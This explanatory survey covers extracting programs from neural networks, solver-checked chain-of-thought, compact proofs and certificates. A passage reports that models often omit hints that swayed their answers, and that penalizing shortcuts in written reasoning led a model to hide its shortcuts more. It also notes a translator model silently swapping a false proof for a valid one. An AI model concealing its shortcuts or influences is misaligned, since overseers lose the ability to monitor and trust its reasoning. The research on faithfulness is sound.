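Some researchers do not see the lack of a short program as a defect. The essay *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* argues that people are not symbolic reasoners by nature either. They learn formal rules with effort, apply them imperfectly and rely on written symbols as external tools. Mathematicians choose which steps to try largely by intuition.

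The essay's main evidence is recent AI mathematics. In 2024, a DeepMind system that reasoned in Lean reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A system that reasoned in ordinary language reached gold the next year, and a general-purpose language model has since found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for almost 90 years. The underlying models probably improved between the two Olympiads, so comparing the results can't isolate the effect of dropping Lean. But these results show that a network can produce excellent symbolic work without a built-in symbolic reasoner.

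This is a strong argument about ability. It also means people can often check the work with a proof checker, without extracting anything from the network. *SAT-RL* (2026) similarly trains models to use symbolic solvers on logic puzzles, so part of the reasoning runs in explicit code.

Some domains are also irregular. A program for English past tenses needs a list of exceptions such as *went*, and a shorter program without them would describe both the language and the network less accurately. Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

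The argument is less reassuring when a network acts directly and leaves nothing to check. An engineer then has to predict its behaviour on new inputs, which is difficult to do from a list of thousands of heuristics, even if the network usually performs well.

### Finding the cause of a failed extraction

The most direct way to check an extraction method is to run it on a network known to contain a short program. The hand-built BERT is one such network, and a tool called Tracr can make others by compiling RASP programs into transformer weights. These networks are unrealistically tidy, but rotating a compiled transformer in the way that MIPS undoes would spread each variable over many neurons without changing the output. If a method fails on the rotated network, its failure on a trained network is little evidence that the trained network has no short program.

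| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The method fails on a network built from a known program | The method is too weak | Improve it on built networks, including rotated ones, before returning to trained ones |
| The network is accurate on one sampling of the problems and fails on another | A statistical shortcut | Edit problems so that the suspected cue and the right answer disagree |
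| Switching off one group of neurons lowers accuracy only partly, and mainly on matching inputs | Many small heuristics | Try to describe the groups as functions of a few common variables |
| A probe can read a variable, but changing it does not change the output as predicted | The network does not use it, uses it in another form, or stores it in several places | Try a continuous version, intervene in several places at once, and see whether errors cluster near a threshold |
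| No single neuron matches a concept | Superposition | Look for sparse features, or train a sparse model alongside the network, and intervene on what they find |
| The extracted program keeps growing as counterexamples arrive | The formal language is too weak, or the domain is irregular | Allow counters or continuous variables, then a short rule with a list of exceptions |
| Networks with equal scores give different programs | The training data do not determine the computation | Run each network on inputs where the programs disagree |

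## Turning a language model's written reasoning into checked proofs

The steps a language model writes before an answer are available as text, even when nobody can extract a program from its weights. A translator, usually another language model, can turn each step into a formula, and a logic solver can check whether that formula follows from the earlier ones. This method needs no access to the weights, but it checks only the written steps.

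### From sentences to formulas

Early systems such as LINC and Logic-LM, both from 2023, used the language model only to translate a problem into logical formulas and left the reasoning to a prover or solver. Logic-LM also repaired its formulas over several rounds. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) instead checks reasoning that a model has already written.

In their example, the question is whether Charlie qualifies for a benefit in 2023. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. According to a source document, children under 21 who live with a parent qualify.

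| Written step | Formula | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | birthYear(charlie) = 2005, LivesWith(charlie, bob), Parent(bob, charlie) | The question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18 | Common sense: age is at most the current year minus the year of birth |
| A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies | For every x, if age(x, 2023) ≤ 18 and x lives with a parent, then Qualifies(x) | The document's rule for children under 21 |
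| Charlie qualifies in 2023 | Qualifies(charlie) | The earlier steps |

VeriCoT checks the steps in order. A step passes if its formula follows from what VeriCoT has already accepted, and VeriCoT records a contradiction if the formula conflicts with it. Otherwise, a language model suggests a missing premise from the question, the document or common sense, and the solver tries again with that premise. A step that still doesn't follow is "ungrounded", and one that the translator cannot express is "untranslatable". VeriCoT returns these errors to the model, which rewrites its reasoning.

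The result depends heavily on which premises the language model supplies. Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT would report a contradiction if the second step were "Charlie is at most 15". By their own definitions, the step would be ungrounded rather than contradictory, because the premise only limits Charlie's age to at most 18, and an age of 14 satisfies both limits. A contradiction would also require a lower limit, such as the fact that someone born in 2005 is at least 17 in 2023.

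### Supplying the missing premises

Written reasoning leaves out most of its premises. With premise generation off, VeriCoT passed at most 3.3% of the chains of thought on each of three datasets. The table shows the results, in percent, with premise generation on. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, did the reasoning and the translating.

| Dataset | Chains that passed | Correct answers among those | Correct answers overall | Chains that passed after feedback | Correct answers overall after feedback |
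|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (artificial facts and rules) | 45.2 | 94.1 | 75.8 | 60.1 | 74.1 |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 25.3 | 84.3 | 81.4 | 33.4 | 82.0 |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2 | 87.0 | 80.0 | 25.2 | 81.4 |

Passing the check was good evidence that the answer was right on ProofWriter, but on BioASQ passing made a difference of only three percentage points. Returning the errors to the model made more chains pass but changed the share of correct answers by less than two percentage points, so the rewriting mainly made the reasoning easier to check.

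A premise generator can also make any step follow by proposing the step itself as a premise. VeriCoT therefore has an optional stage in which a language model judges the premises. On tax law, the model rated 83.9% of the commonsense premises acceptable. If errors are independent, the chance that three such premises are all acceptable is only about 59%. The model's judgments can also be wrong. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT proves only that the formulas follow from the premises, not that the premises or the original sentences are correct.

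### Translation errors

Some translation errors, such as a missing bracket, are easy to notice because they stop the solver from running. Others produce a formula that runs but has the wrong meaning. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) gives the example of a translator that writes *like* in one formula and *likes* in another, which the solver treats as unrelated predicates. A translator can also drop a "for all" or invent a premise.

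An ordinary sentence can have more than one correct translation. "Every student read a book" could mean that they all read the same book or that each read a different one, and a conclusion may follow from only one of these readings. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) lists this kind of ambiguity among the main difficulties, along with unclear reference, negation, modality and unstated background knowledge. The Charlie example has a smaller problem of this kind because the formula *Qualifies(charlie)* leaves out the year, which matters only if someone asks about two different years.

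A capable translator may also correct the reasoning instead of transcribing it. The prompt in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) forbids this and requires the translator to keep the error when it turns a wrong step into a formula. It also tells the translator to leave a step blank if the available predicates cannot express it. These instructions do not guarantee that the translator follows them.

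*Sage* (2026) translates mathematical statements into Lean, checks the syntax and meaning of each draft in a separate stage, and then corrects the draft in another. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) describes a system that translates one proof step at a time and returns any errors to the model. Its developers inspected every translated step by hand, because a bad translation can create errors that are not in the text or hide ones that are. Hand inspection is more reliable but too slow for routine use.

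### Typed chain-of-thought

Perrier avoids some of the translation problem by having GPT-5 write a small typed program from the start. The program lists the numbers in the problem, the operations on them and the answer. Each number has a unit, such as a count or US dollars.

The type system has only a few rules. Addition and subtraction require both numbers to have the same unit. Multiplying by a dollar amount gives dollars. Dividing by a dollar amount is invalid, which would rule out ordinary calculations such as dividing $12 by $3 to find how many $3 tickets someone can buy.

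The checker turns each program into a graph, with one kind of node for values and another for operations. Arrows lead from each value to the operation that uses it, and from the operation to its result. The checker then applies one of two acceptance rules, which Perrier calls gates.

| Requirement | Relaxed gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|
| Operations with suitable inputs, such as two numbers | At least 30% | At least 80% |
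| Operations with valid units | No requirement | At least 80% |
| A path from the given numbers to the answer | Required | Required |
| Numerical consistency | No requirement | Required |

GPT-5 writes three programs for each problem, and the system returns the most common answer among the programs that the gate accepts. If the gate rejects all three, the system gives no answer.

In one of Perrier's examples, the task is to find Joseph's total spending over two months, given that he spent $500 in May and $60 less in June. GPT-5's program labels the 60 as a count.

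| Line | Unit | Checker's result |
|---|---|---|
| v1 = 500 | dollars | Given number |
| v2 = 60 | count | Given number |
| t1 = v1 − v2 = 440 | none | Invalid, because it subtracts a count from dollars |
| t2 = v1 + t1 = 940 | dollars, but uncertain | Counted as valid |

Both operations have two numbers as inputs, so the first score is 100%. Only one of the two has valid units, so the second score is 50%. A path leads from the given numbers to 940. The relaxed gate therefore accepts the program and the strict gate rejects it. (Elsewhere, Perrier excludes invalid steps from the graph, which would break the path and make both gates reject it.)

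The problem requires subtracting $60 from $500, but the strict gate rejected this correct arithmetic because of a translation error. The only mistake is the label on the 60. Perrier, however, presents the rejection as the unit check catching an invalid operation.

Both gates would accept the opposite mistake. If GPT-5 misread "$60 less" as "$60" and wrote 500 + 60 = 560, every number would still be in dollars and a path would still lead to the answer. The types show that the parts of the calculation fit together, but not that it is the right calculation for the problem.

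### What the experiment shows

Perrier tested the method on 199 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K. It answered 69.8% correctly with the relaxed gate and 54.3% with the strict one, while GPT-5 scored 19.6% when it gave only an answer. The relaxed gate accepted at least one program for 140 problems, and the reported accuracy implies that the system got 139 of them right. Nearly all the problems it failed to solve were therefore among the 59 it left unanswered.

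The 50-point improvement over the baseline is poor evidence that type checking helps, because the model was not allowed to write any reasoning in the baseline. Writing out the steps may account for much of it. Even the programs that the relaxed gate rejected were right 40.9% of the time, about twice the baseline's rate. A fairer comparison would let GPT-5 reason in ordinary sentences and take the most common of three answers. Perrier lists baselines of this kind among the notebook's contents, but reports no results for them in the paper.

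Perrier also reports that accuracy fell to 35.7% when the system used every program instead of only the accepted ones. This is hard to reconcile with another table in the paper, where 762 of 1,200 runs were right. If the runs were spread evenly over the problems, picking one at random for each problem would give an expected accuracy of 63.5%.

Perrier also doesn't explain the number of runs. Three runs on each of 199 problems would make 597. The 140 problems with an accepted program could have at most 420 accepted runs, but the table lists 586. Six runs on each of 200 problems would make 1,200, but Perrier describes no such set-up. The best evidence for the method is that accepted runs were right 87.2% of the time, more than twice the rate for rejected runs. That comparison depends on the same unexplained counts, so someone would need to repeat the experiment before relying on it.

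### Where mathematics differs

In mathematics, models can now write proofs that pass a proof checker, even for major open problems. In 2026 OpenAI published Lean proofs that solutions to the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. The Navier–Stokes question had been a Millennium Prize Problem since 2000. Lean's library contains many of the definitions and theorems that a proof needs, so mathematicians also have an agreed source of premises. No comparable library exists for medicine or everyday common sense.

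A person still has to confirm that the formal theorem is the intended one. Beyond that, a correct Lean proof establishes the theorem but may differ from the proof that the model wrote in English. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the claim that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof, which factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. At x = 0 this product is −1, while p(0) is 1. GPT-6 Astra returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)². Lean's acceptance therefore revealed nothing about the argument it was supposed to check.

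This happens because the usual procedure keeps revising the Lean proof until the checker accepts it, and uses the English proof only as a guide. Any valid proof counts as a success. If the original argument is wrong, the translator has to replace it to succeed.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One estimate in the written version needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. For another estimate, the Lean version proves a different bound by a different argument. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and the theorem holds either way. But a reader who wants to rely on an intermediate result still has to check the written version.

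They also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the undecidable question of whether any given program will eventually stop. This rules out a translator guaranteed to work on every text, but we can infer little from it about how often a good translator makes mistakes on ordinary texts.

### A valid proof that the model did not use

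If the translation and the premises are both correct, the proof shows that the answer follows from the premises. But the model may have reached the answer in another way, as Claude did when it added 36 and 59. Perrier concedes that the written steps in the experiment do not necessarily determine the model's output. In 19% of the certified runs, the typed program matched less than half of the written reasoning.

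Researchers often measure this problem by adding a hint to a question. *CRoS* (2026) starts with questions that a model answers correctly and adds hints that suggest a wrong answer. It counts only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, since the hint evidently influenced those. If the model switches on 40 questions and its reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence on 10 of them, the model scores 25%.

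Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, with six kinds of hint and 498 multiple-choice questions. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the cases where it changed their answer. An earlier study had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These rates depend on who or what judges whether the reasoning acknowledges a hint. Three automatic methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

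The choice of text to formalise also matters. Using a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of an influence in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers they showed to the user. A proof built from the answer would often leave out an influence that the private reasoning mentions.

A proof checker could catch some unacknowledged hints. If a hint leads the model to a wrong answer, the model's argument must contain a bad step or a false premise. But if the hint leads to the right answer, the model can write a valid proof without mentioning the hint. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2%. On those puzzles, the model rarely acknowledged the hints that a proof checker would be least likely to catch.

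Training can make written reasoning less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalized shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. The share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The run was small and not part of any production model. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

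This result suggests caution when training models to pass a proof checker. Feng and colleagues trained a smaller model to prefer reasoning that VeriCoT accepted, and more of its reasoning chains then passed. That training also optimises the written reasoning, although it rewards valid steps instead of penalising shortcuts. It might teach the model to reason better, or only to write explanations that are easier to check. Pass rates and correct answers cannot fully distinguish the two.

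### When validity is enough

For some uses, it does not matter how the model reached its answer. A theorem is true if its proof is valid, even if the model guessed the result first and found the proof later. Someone who wants to know whether they qualify for a benefit mainly needs an argument that starts from the actual law and the facts of their case. In vericoding, too, the proof is about the program, not the model that wrote it.

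Knowing that the reasoning is valid is not enough to predict what the model will do on the next question, or to find out whether a hint or a bias influenced the model.

One way to narrow the gap is to have a solver compute the answer from the formulas, as LINC and Logic-LM did. The reasoning from the formulas to the answer is then faithful by construction, but the model may still have guessed the answer first and chosen formulas that lead to it. Young also points out that this approach does not extend to open-ended reasoning that nobody can translate into symbols.

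## Testing whether the extracted structure matches the model

The table lists the main ways to compare an extracted program with the network it came from, starting with the weakest.

| Test | What a pass establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on sampled inputs | Mismatches are rare on inputs drawn in the same way | Rare or unfamiliar inputs, and any difference in method that leaves the outputs alone |
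| Intervention | The network responds to the changes tried as the program predicts | Changes nobody tried, and other programs that predict the same responses |
| Proof | The stated property holds for every input in the stated set | Everything outside the statement, which often includes the mechanism |

The order is imperfect because a proof covers more inputs than an intervention, while an intervention tests the mechanism more directly. A program can therefore pass either one and fail the other.

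### Agreement on sampled inputs

If a program and a network give different outputs on a share p of inputs, the chance of finding no mismatch in 3,000 independent samples is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. Finding no mismatch in 3,000 samples therefore gives 95% confidence that the mismatch rate is below about 0.1%. In general, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of samples, so lowering it to 0.01% requires 30,000 samples.

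This limit applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test samples. For example, the BERT network that Zhang and colleagues trained on rule-first problems would have closely matched forward chaining on those problems, but not on the harder label-first ones. Sampling can also easily miss rare failures. If the extracted structure and the model disagree on one input in a million, 3,000 samples will miss the disagreement 99.7% of the time.

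As with the D-RASP programs, small errors add up over a whole output. If a program matches the network on 99% of tokens and its errors are independent, it matches only 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, of 20-token sequences in full. A match rate also needs a baseline. If a network answers "no" on 95% of inputs, a program that always answers "no" matches it 95% of the time.

### Changing the network's internal state

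Suppose an extracted program adds three numbers by computing s = a + b and then s + c. It outputs 6 for the input (1, 2, 3). For (4, 5, 1), s is 9. If we run the program on the first input but set s to 9, it outputs 12. To test whether the network works the same way, we run it on both inputs, copy the activations that supposedly store s from the second run into the first, and check whether the output changes from 6 to 12. A network that adds b and c first would give the same sums in normal use, but it has no s to copy, so this test can tell it apart from a network that computes s, which comparing outputs on sampled inputs cannot do.

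Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the program and the network agree. A low score is evidence against the program, but it may also be low because the researcher looked for s in the wrong place, which was one possible explanation for Dalton's failed attempts to switch a carry.

A high score is weaker evidence that the extracted structure matches the model than it seems. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied small networks that receive two rearrangements of five objects and output the result of performing one after the other. An earlier study had proposed that each neuron treats certain families of rearrangements, called cosets, alike, and had tested this with interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network that they knew could not work that way, and the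 results also favored the coset explanation.

The test also becomes less informative if researchers have too much freedom in deciding where a variable is stored. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that, under mild assumptions, any network can count as implementing any algorithm for the task if any function may translate activations into program variables. Researchers therefore need to restrict the translation in advance, for example to linear functions.

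Another common intervention switches off everything in the network outside the part being explained. In *Certified Circuits* (2026), the remaining parts reached 95% accuracy on ImageNet photographs, compared with 83% for parts chosen by a baseline method. They matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy on every dataset. But a part that is more accurate than the full network must differ from it on some inputs, and those differences would count as errors in a test of faithfulness.

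### Compact proofs

Someone who understands a network should be able to prove how well it performs without running it on every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) turns this idea into a test, using transformers that receive four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. A computer can try all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs in a minute or so, but with 20 numbers there would be about 10³⁶, too many to try.

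Each proof combines a program that computes a lower bound on the network's accuracy from its weights with a mathematical argument that this bound is valid for any weights. A wrong explanation can therefore make the bound uselessly low, but not false. The length of the proof is the amount of computation needed to check it. Gross explains in AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, a podcast interview, that this excludes the time spent studying the network to find the proof.

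The transformers have one attention head and no MLP. Gross and colleagues found that the models attend more to larger numbers, with each increase of one multiplying the attention by about 3.4, and copy what they attend to. Using even a little of this explanation makes the proof much less work. For the input (10, 20, 30, 5), the proof checks simpler inputs with the same maximum and the same last number, such as (30, 10, 10, 5) and (30, 20, 20, 5). If the network gets all of these right, a theorem about this architecture guarantees that it also gets the original right. The proof therefore needs to cover only inputs with at most three different numbers.

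Shorter proofs use more of the explanation, for example that attention hardly depends on the last number. The table gives averages over 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the rest of the explanation as well | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a technique for adding up errors more tightly | about 2 million | 34.9% |

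The program "output the largest number" always gives the correct answer on this task, so a guarantee about the network's accuracy is also a guarantee about match accuracy, and it covers every input instead of a sample. The short proofs also provide evidence about the mechanism. They replace the network's attention matrix with a simpler one expected from the explanation, and networks whose real matrix was closer to the simpler one tended to get better guarantees for the same amount of computation.

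*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that this method can assess the accuracy and simplicity of an explanation from any source. The method gives no credit for a list of outputs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) criticises an earlier analysis of modular addition for describing an MLP by running it on every input, which only lists the outputs and compresses nothing.

Wu and colleagues used compact proofs to compare two explanations of the networks that combine rearrangements. Their verifier builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculates a bound on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the right answer leads by 4 points in the idealised network, and each real score is within 1.5 points of its idealised value, the right answer must still lead by at least 1 point in the real network. The verifier then counts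 the real network as correct on that input.

The coset explanation guaranteed 0% accuracy for all 100 networks. Wu and colleagues' own explanation, which combines the coset explanation with another earlier one, guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it took to run every input. For most of the rest it guaranteed nothing. Wu and colleagues inspected these networks and found that many did not fit the explanation. Some, for example, lacked neurons that it required. This is a good result for the test, because interventions had not exposed those gaps.

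However, a poor bound is only weak evidence against an explanation. The coset explanation describes the neurons correctly but incompletely, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have translated it into a proof more pessimistically than necessary.

### Errors without structure

The main obstacle to larger proofs is noise. Suppose 100 small errors each add or subtract 0.1. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 1, but a proof that uses no information about the signs has to allow for 10. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they approximated each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately. The actual error in the product was small, but the worst case was orders of magnitude larger, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate. Training networks to suppress the noise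 might help. Another option is to estimate the typical error instead of bounding the worst case, but the result would no longer have the certainty of a proof.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to generate these proofs without analysing each network by hand. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on several layers at once. Its features interact as they pass through the network, so treating them one at a time in a proof introduces error. The paper turns this error into a penalty for training better crosscoders. In one layer of a small story-writing model, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's performance when the crosscoder was trained with the penalty, and 10% when it was trained without it. The method gives meaningful bounds for single MLP layers, but current crosscoders leave too much error for a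 useful bound on a whole model.

### What BlockCert and Prophecy certify

Some tools attach certificates to larger networks. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) divides a language model into its blocks (each an attention layer followed by an MLP) and rewrites each block in an explicit format that a small program can run. The certificate records how closely the rewritten version reproduced the original's activations and losses on a set of prompts. It also contains cryptographic hashes, which reveal whether anyone has changed the files. A verification tool can rerun the comparison and confirm the figures.

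The certificate therefore establishes that these files produce these figures on these prompts. The test of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, used four ordinary prompts and ten harder ones, with 341 tokens in all. Close agreement was also to be expected, because in every experiment the new block copied the original's weights. The copy was no shorter or easier to understand than the original, and Andric acknowledges that working out what the weights mean is a separate task.

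BlockCert also includes a theorem, proved in Lean, about how errors build up. If a block can magnify a difference between two inputs by at most a factor L, then

total error ≤ sum over blocks of (the block's own error × the product of L for all later blocks)

With two blocks that each have an error of 0.1 and an L of 3, the total error is at most 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The theorem requires the error limits to hold for every input, but BlockCert measures them only on its prompts. The magnification limits are also very large. Andric calculated values between about 160,000 and 600,000 for five of TinyLlama's 22 blocks. If the model had only those five blocks, the formula would allow the first block's error of 0.002 to grow to about 6 × 10¹⁸. The largest error observed in the full model was about 2.

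*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) extracts rules of the form "if these neurons have values in these ranges, the network outputs this class". It records a layer's activations on many inputs and fits a decision tree to them. It can then test each rule on new data, or pass it to Marabou, a solver that searches for counterexamples. Marabou's proof covers only inputs whose pixels and neuron values stay within the ranges found among the training examples that satisfy the rule. If the solver fails, Prophecy narrows these ranges, if necessary to a single example, where the check always succeeds but establishes almost nothing.

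On a network that classifies handwritten digits, Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. But the rule uses a layer with ten neurons, one for each digit, and requires neuron 5 to exceed 2,202.6 and every other neuron except 9 to stay below 1,779. It therefore nearly restates that 5 has the highest score. A rule for the digit 2 used an earlier layer and was more informative, but after 20 minutes Marabou had ruled out only six of the nine wrong answers and had run out of time on the other three.

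A proved rule guarantees the model's output only for inputs inside its box. The rule for 5 applied to about 78% of the relevant test images, and the rule for 2 to about 18%. Gopinath and colleagues also extracted unproved rules from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to predict when it would classify cars and trucks correctly. All these rules fitted the training data perfectly, but on new images the rules for correct classifications were right 67% of the time and the rule for errors 36%. With 263,168 activations to choose from and only 497 images, a decision tree can easily find patterns that are due to chance.

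### The cost of checking rules

Marabou's timeouts are unsurprising, because *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) proves that deciding whether a rule holds for a given network is co-NP-complete. A single counterexample can show that a rule is wrong, but there may be no short proof that a rule is right, and co-NP-complete means that the problem is as hard as any of this form. The result covers networks with ReLU neurons (which replace negative values with 0) and networks of simple on–off neurons. It applies to conditions on single inputs, linear conditions, rules that require some number of conditions out of a list, and rules such as "raising this input never lowers that output".

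Wurm also examines sets of rules independently of any particular network. A set is consistent if some network could obey every rule in it, and exhaustive if it allows at most one output for each input. For the first three kinds of rule, checking either property for ReLU networks is co-NP-hard, but for rules about raising and lowering inputs it is trivial. A network that always gives the same output obeys all such rules, whatever that output is, so these sets are always consistent and never exhaustive.

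These are worst-case results, and the proofs work by encoding hard logic problems in networks or rules. They make it very unlikely that any checker could be fast on every network. They do not imply that a particular rule will be slow to check, or affect how quickly someone can confirm a counterexample once found. They also do not rule out proofs of weaker guarantees. A compact proof may fail to certify an input that the network gets right, which lowers the guarantee but saves the work of deciding every case exactly.

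Another of Wurm's theorems shows that if a finite set of the first three kinds of rule is consistent and exhaustive, only a ReLU network with constant output can satisfy it. Suppose a network outputs x for every x between 0 and 1, and a rule states that inputs in this range give outputs in this range. A network whose output differs slightly from x but stays in the range also satisfies the rule. Adding rules with narrower ranges reduces how much the output can differ, but no finite number of them forces it to equal x. Extracted rules that only restrict the output therefore cannot replace such a network exactly, whereas a formula such as "output = x" can. The theorem concerns exact numerical outputs, so a finite set of rules could still describe how a network sorts inputs into classes.

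### When several programs pass

Even perfect scores may not single out one program. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then tried every candidate explanation of certain kinds. Many different parts of the network could compute XOR perfectly on their own, and a single part could have several consistent interpretations as a sequence of logic gates. They also looked in the network for two candidate algorithms, and found each in several different places with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

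XOR of two bits has only four inputs, so the candidate explanations have few chances to disagree. A larger task provides more tests but also far more candidates, so it is unclear whether the problem gets better or worse with size. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether it matters that more than one explanation fits. Any explanation that predicts or controls a network well could be enough for someone with only those goals, but understanding how the network really works requires stricter criteria.

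Some of the surviving programs may be the same algorithm written differently. Sun and Toneva propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all such networks, so they estimate equivalence by comparing internal representations. They make variants of networks A and B by altering components that do not affect the task, then check whether A's representations are closer to its own variant's or to B's, and do the same for B. If both networks use the same algorithm, the two outcomes should be equally likely, and the score is near 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

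They tested this on six hand-written programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sort the list and two look for duplicates. They used 100 networks for each program, and the score was high for networks that shared a program. It averaged 0.43 within the group of sorting programs and 0.01 between the two groups, so the score reflects degrees of similarity. They then applied the method to language models completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Average scores were 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between them, which fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

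The method could make extraction less work. If a small model and a large one score as equivalent on a task, researchers could extract a program from the small one and test it on the large one. They could also compile an extracted program into a transformer and compare that with the original network, which Sun and Toneva did not try. However, the method does not reveal what the shared algorithm is, and for real models someone must first identify which components matter.

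### A checklist for a claimed extraction

1. Does the claim concern the network's outputs or its method, and for which inputs?
2. Is the extracted structure much shorter than the network? A copy of the weights would pass almost any test of agreement.
3. Does the match rate count whole outputs, and how many samples is it based on? What would a trivial program score?
4. Has anyone looked for disagreements, using inputs from a different source and inputs on which rival programs differ?
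5. Did the interventions test predictions that could have failed? Do the same interventions fail on a network known to work differently?
6. Did the researchers decide how to translate activations into program variables before the test, or search until something fitted?
7. If there is a certificate, which exact statement does it support, on which inputs and under which assumptions? Is any numerical bound small enough to be useful?
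8. Which other programs pass the same tests, and do they behave differently on the inputs that matter for the intended use?
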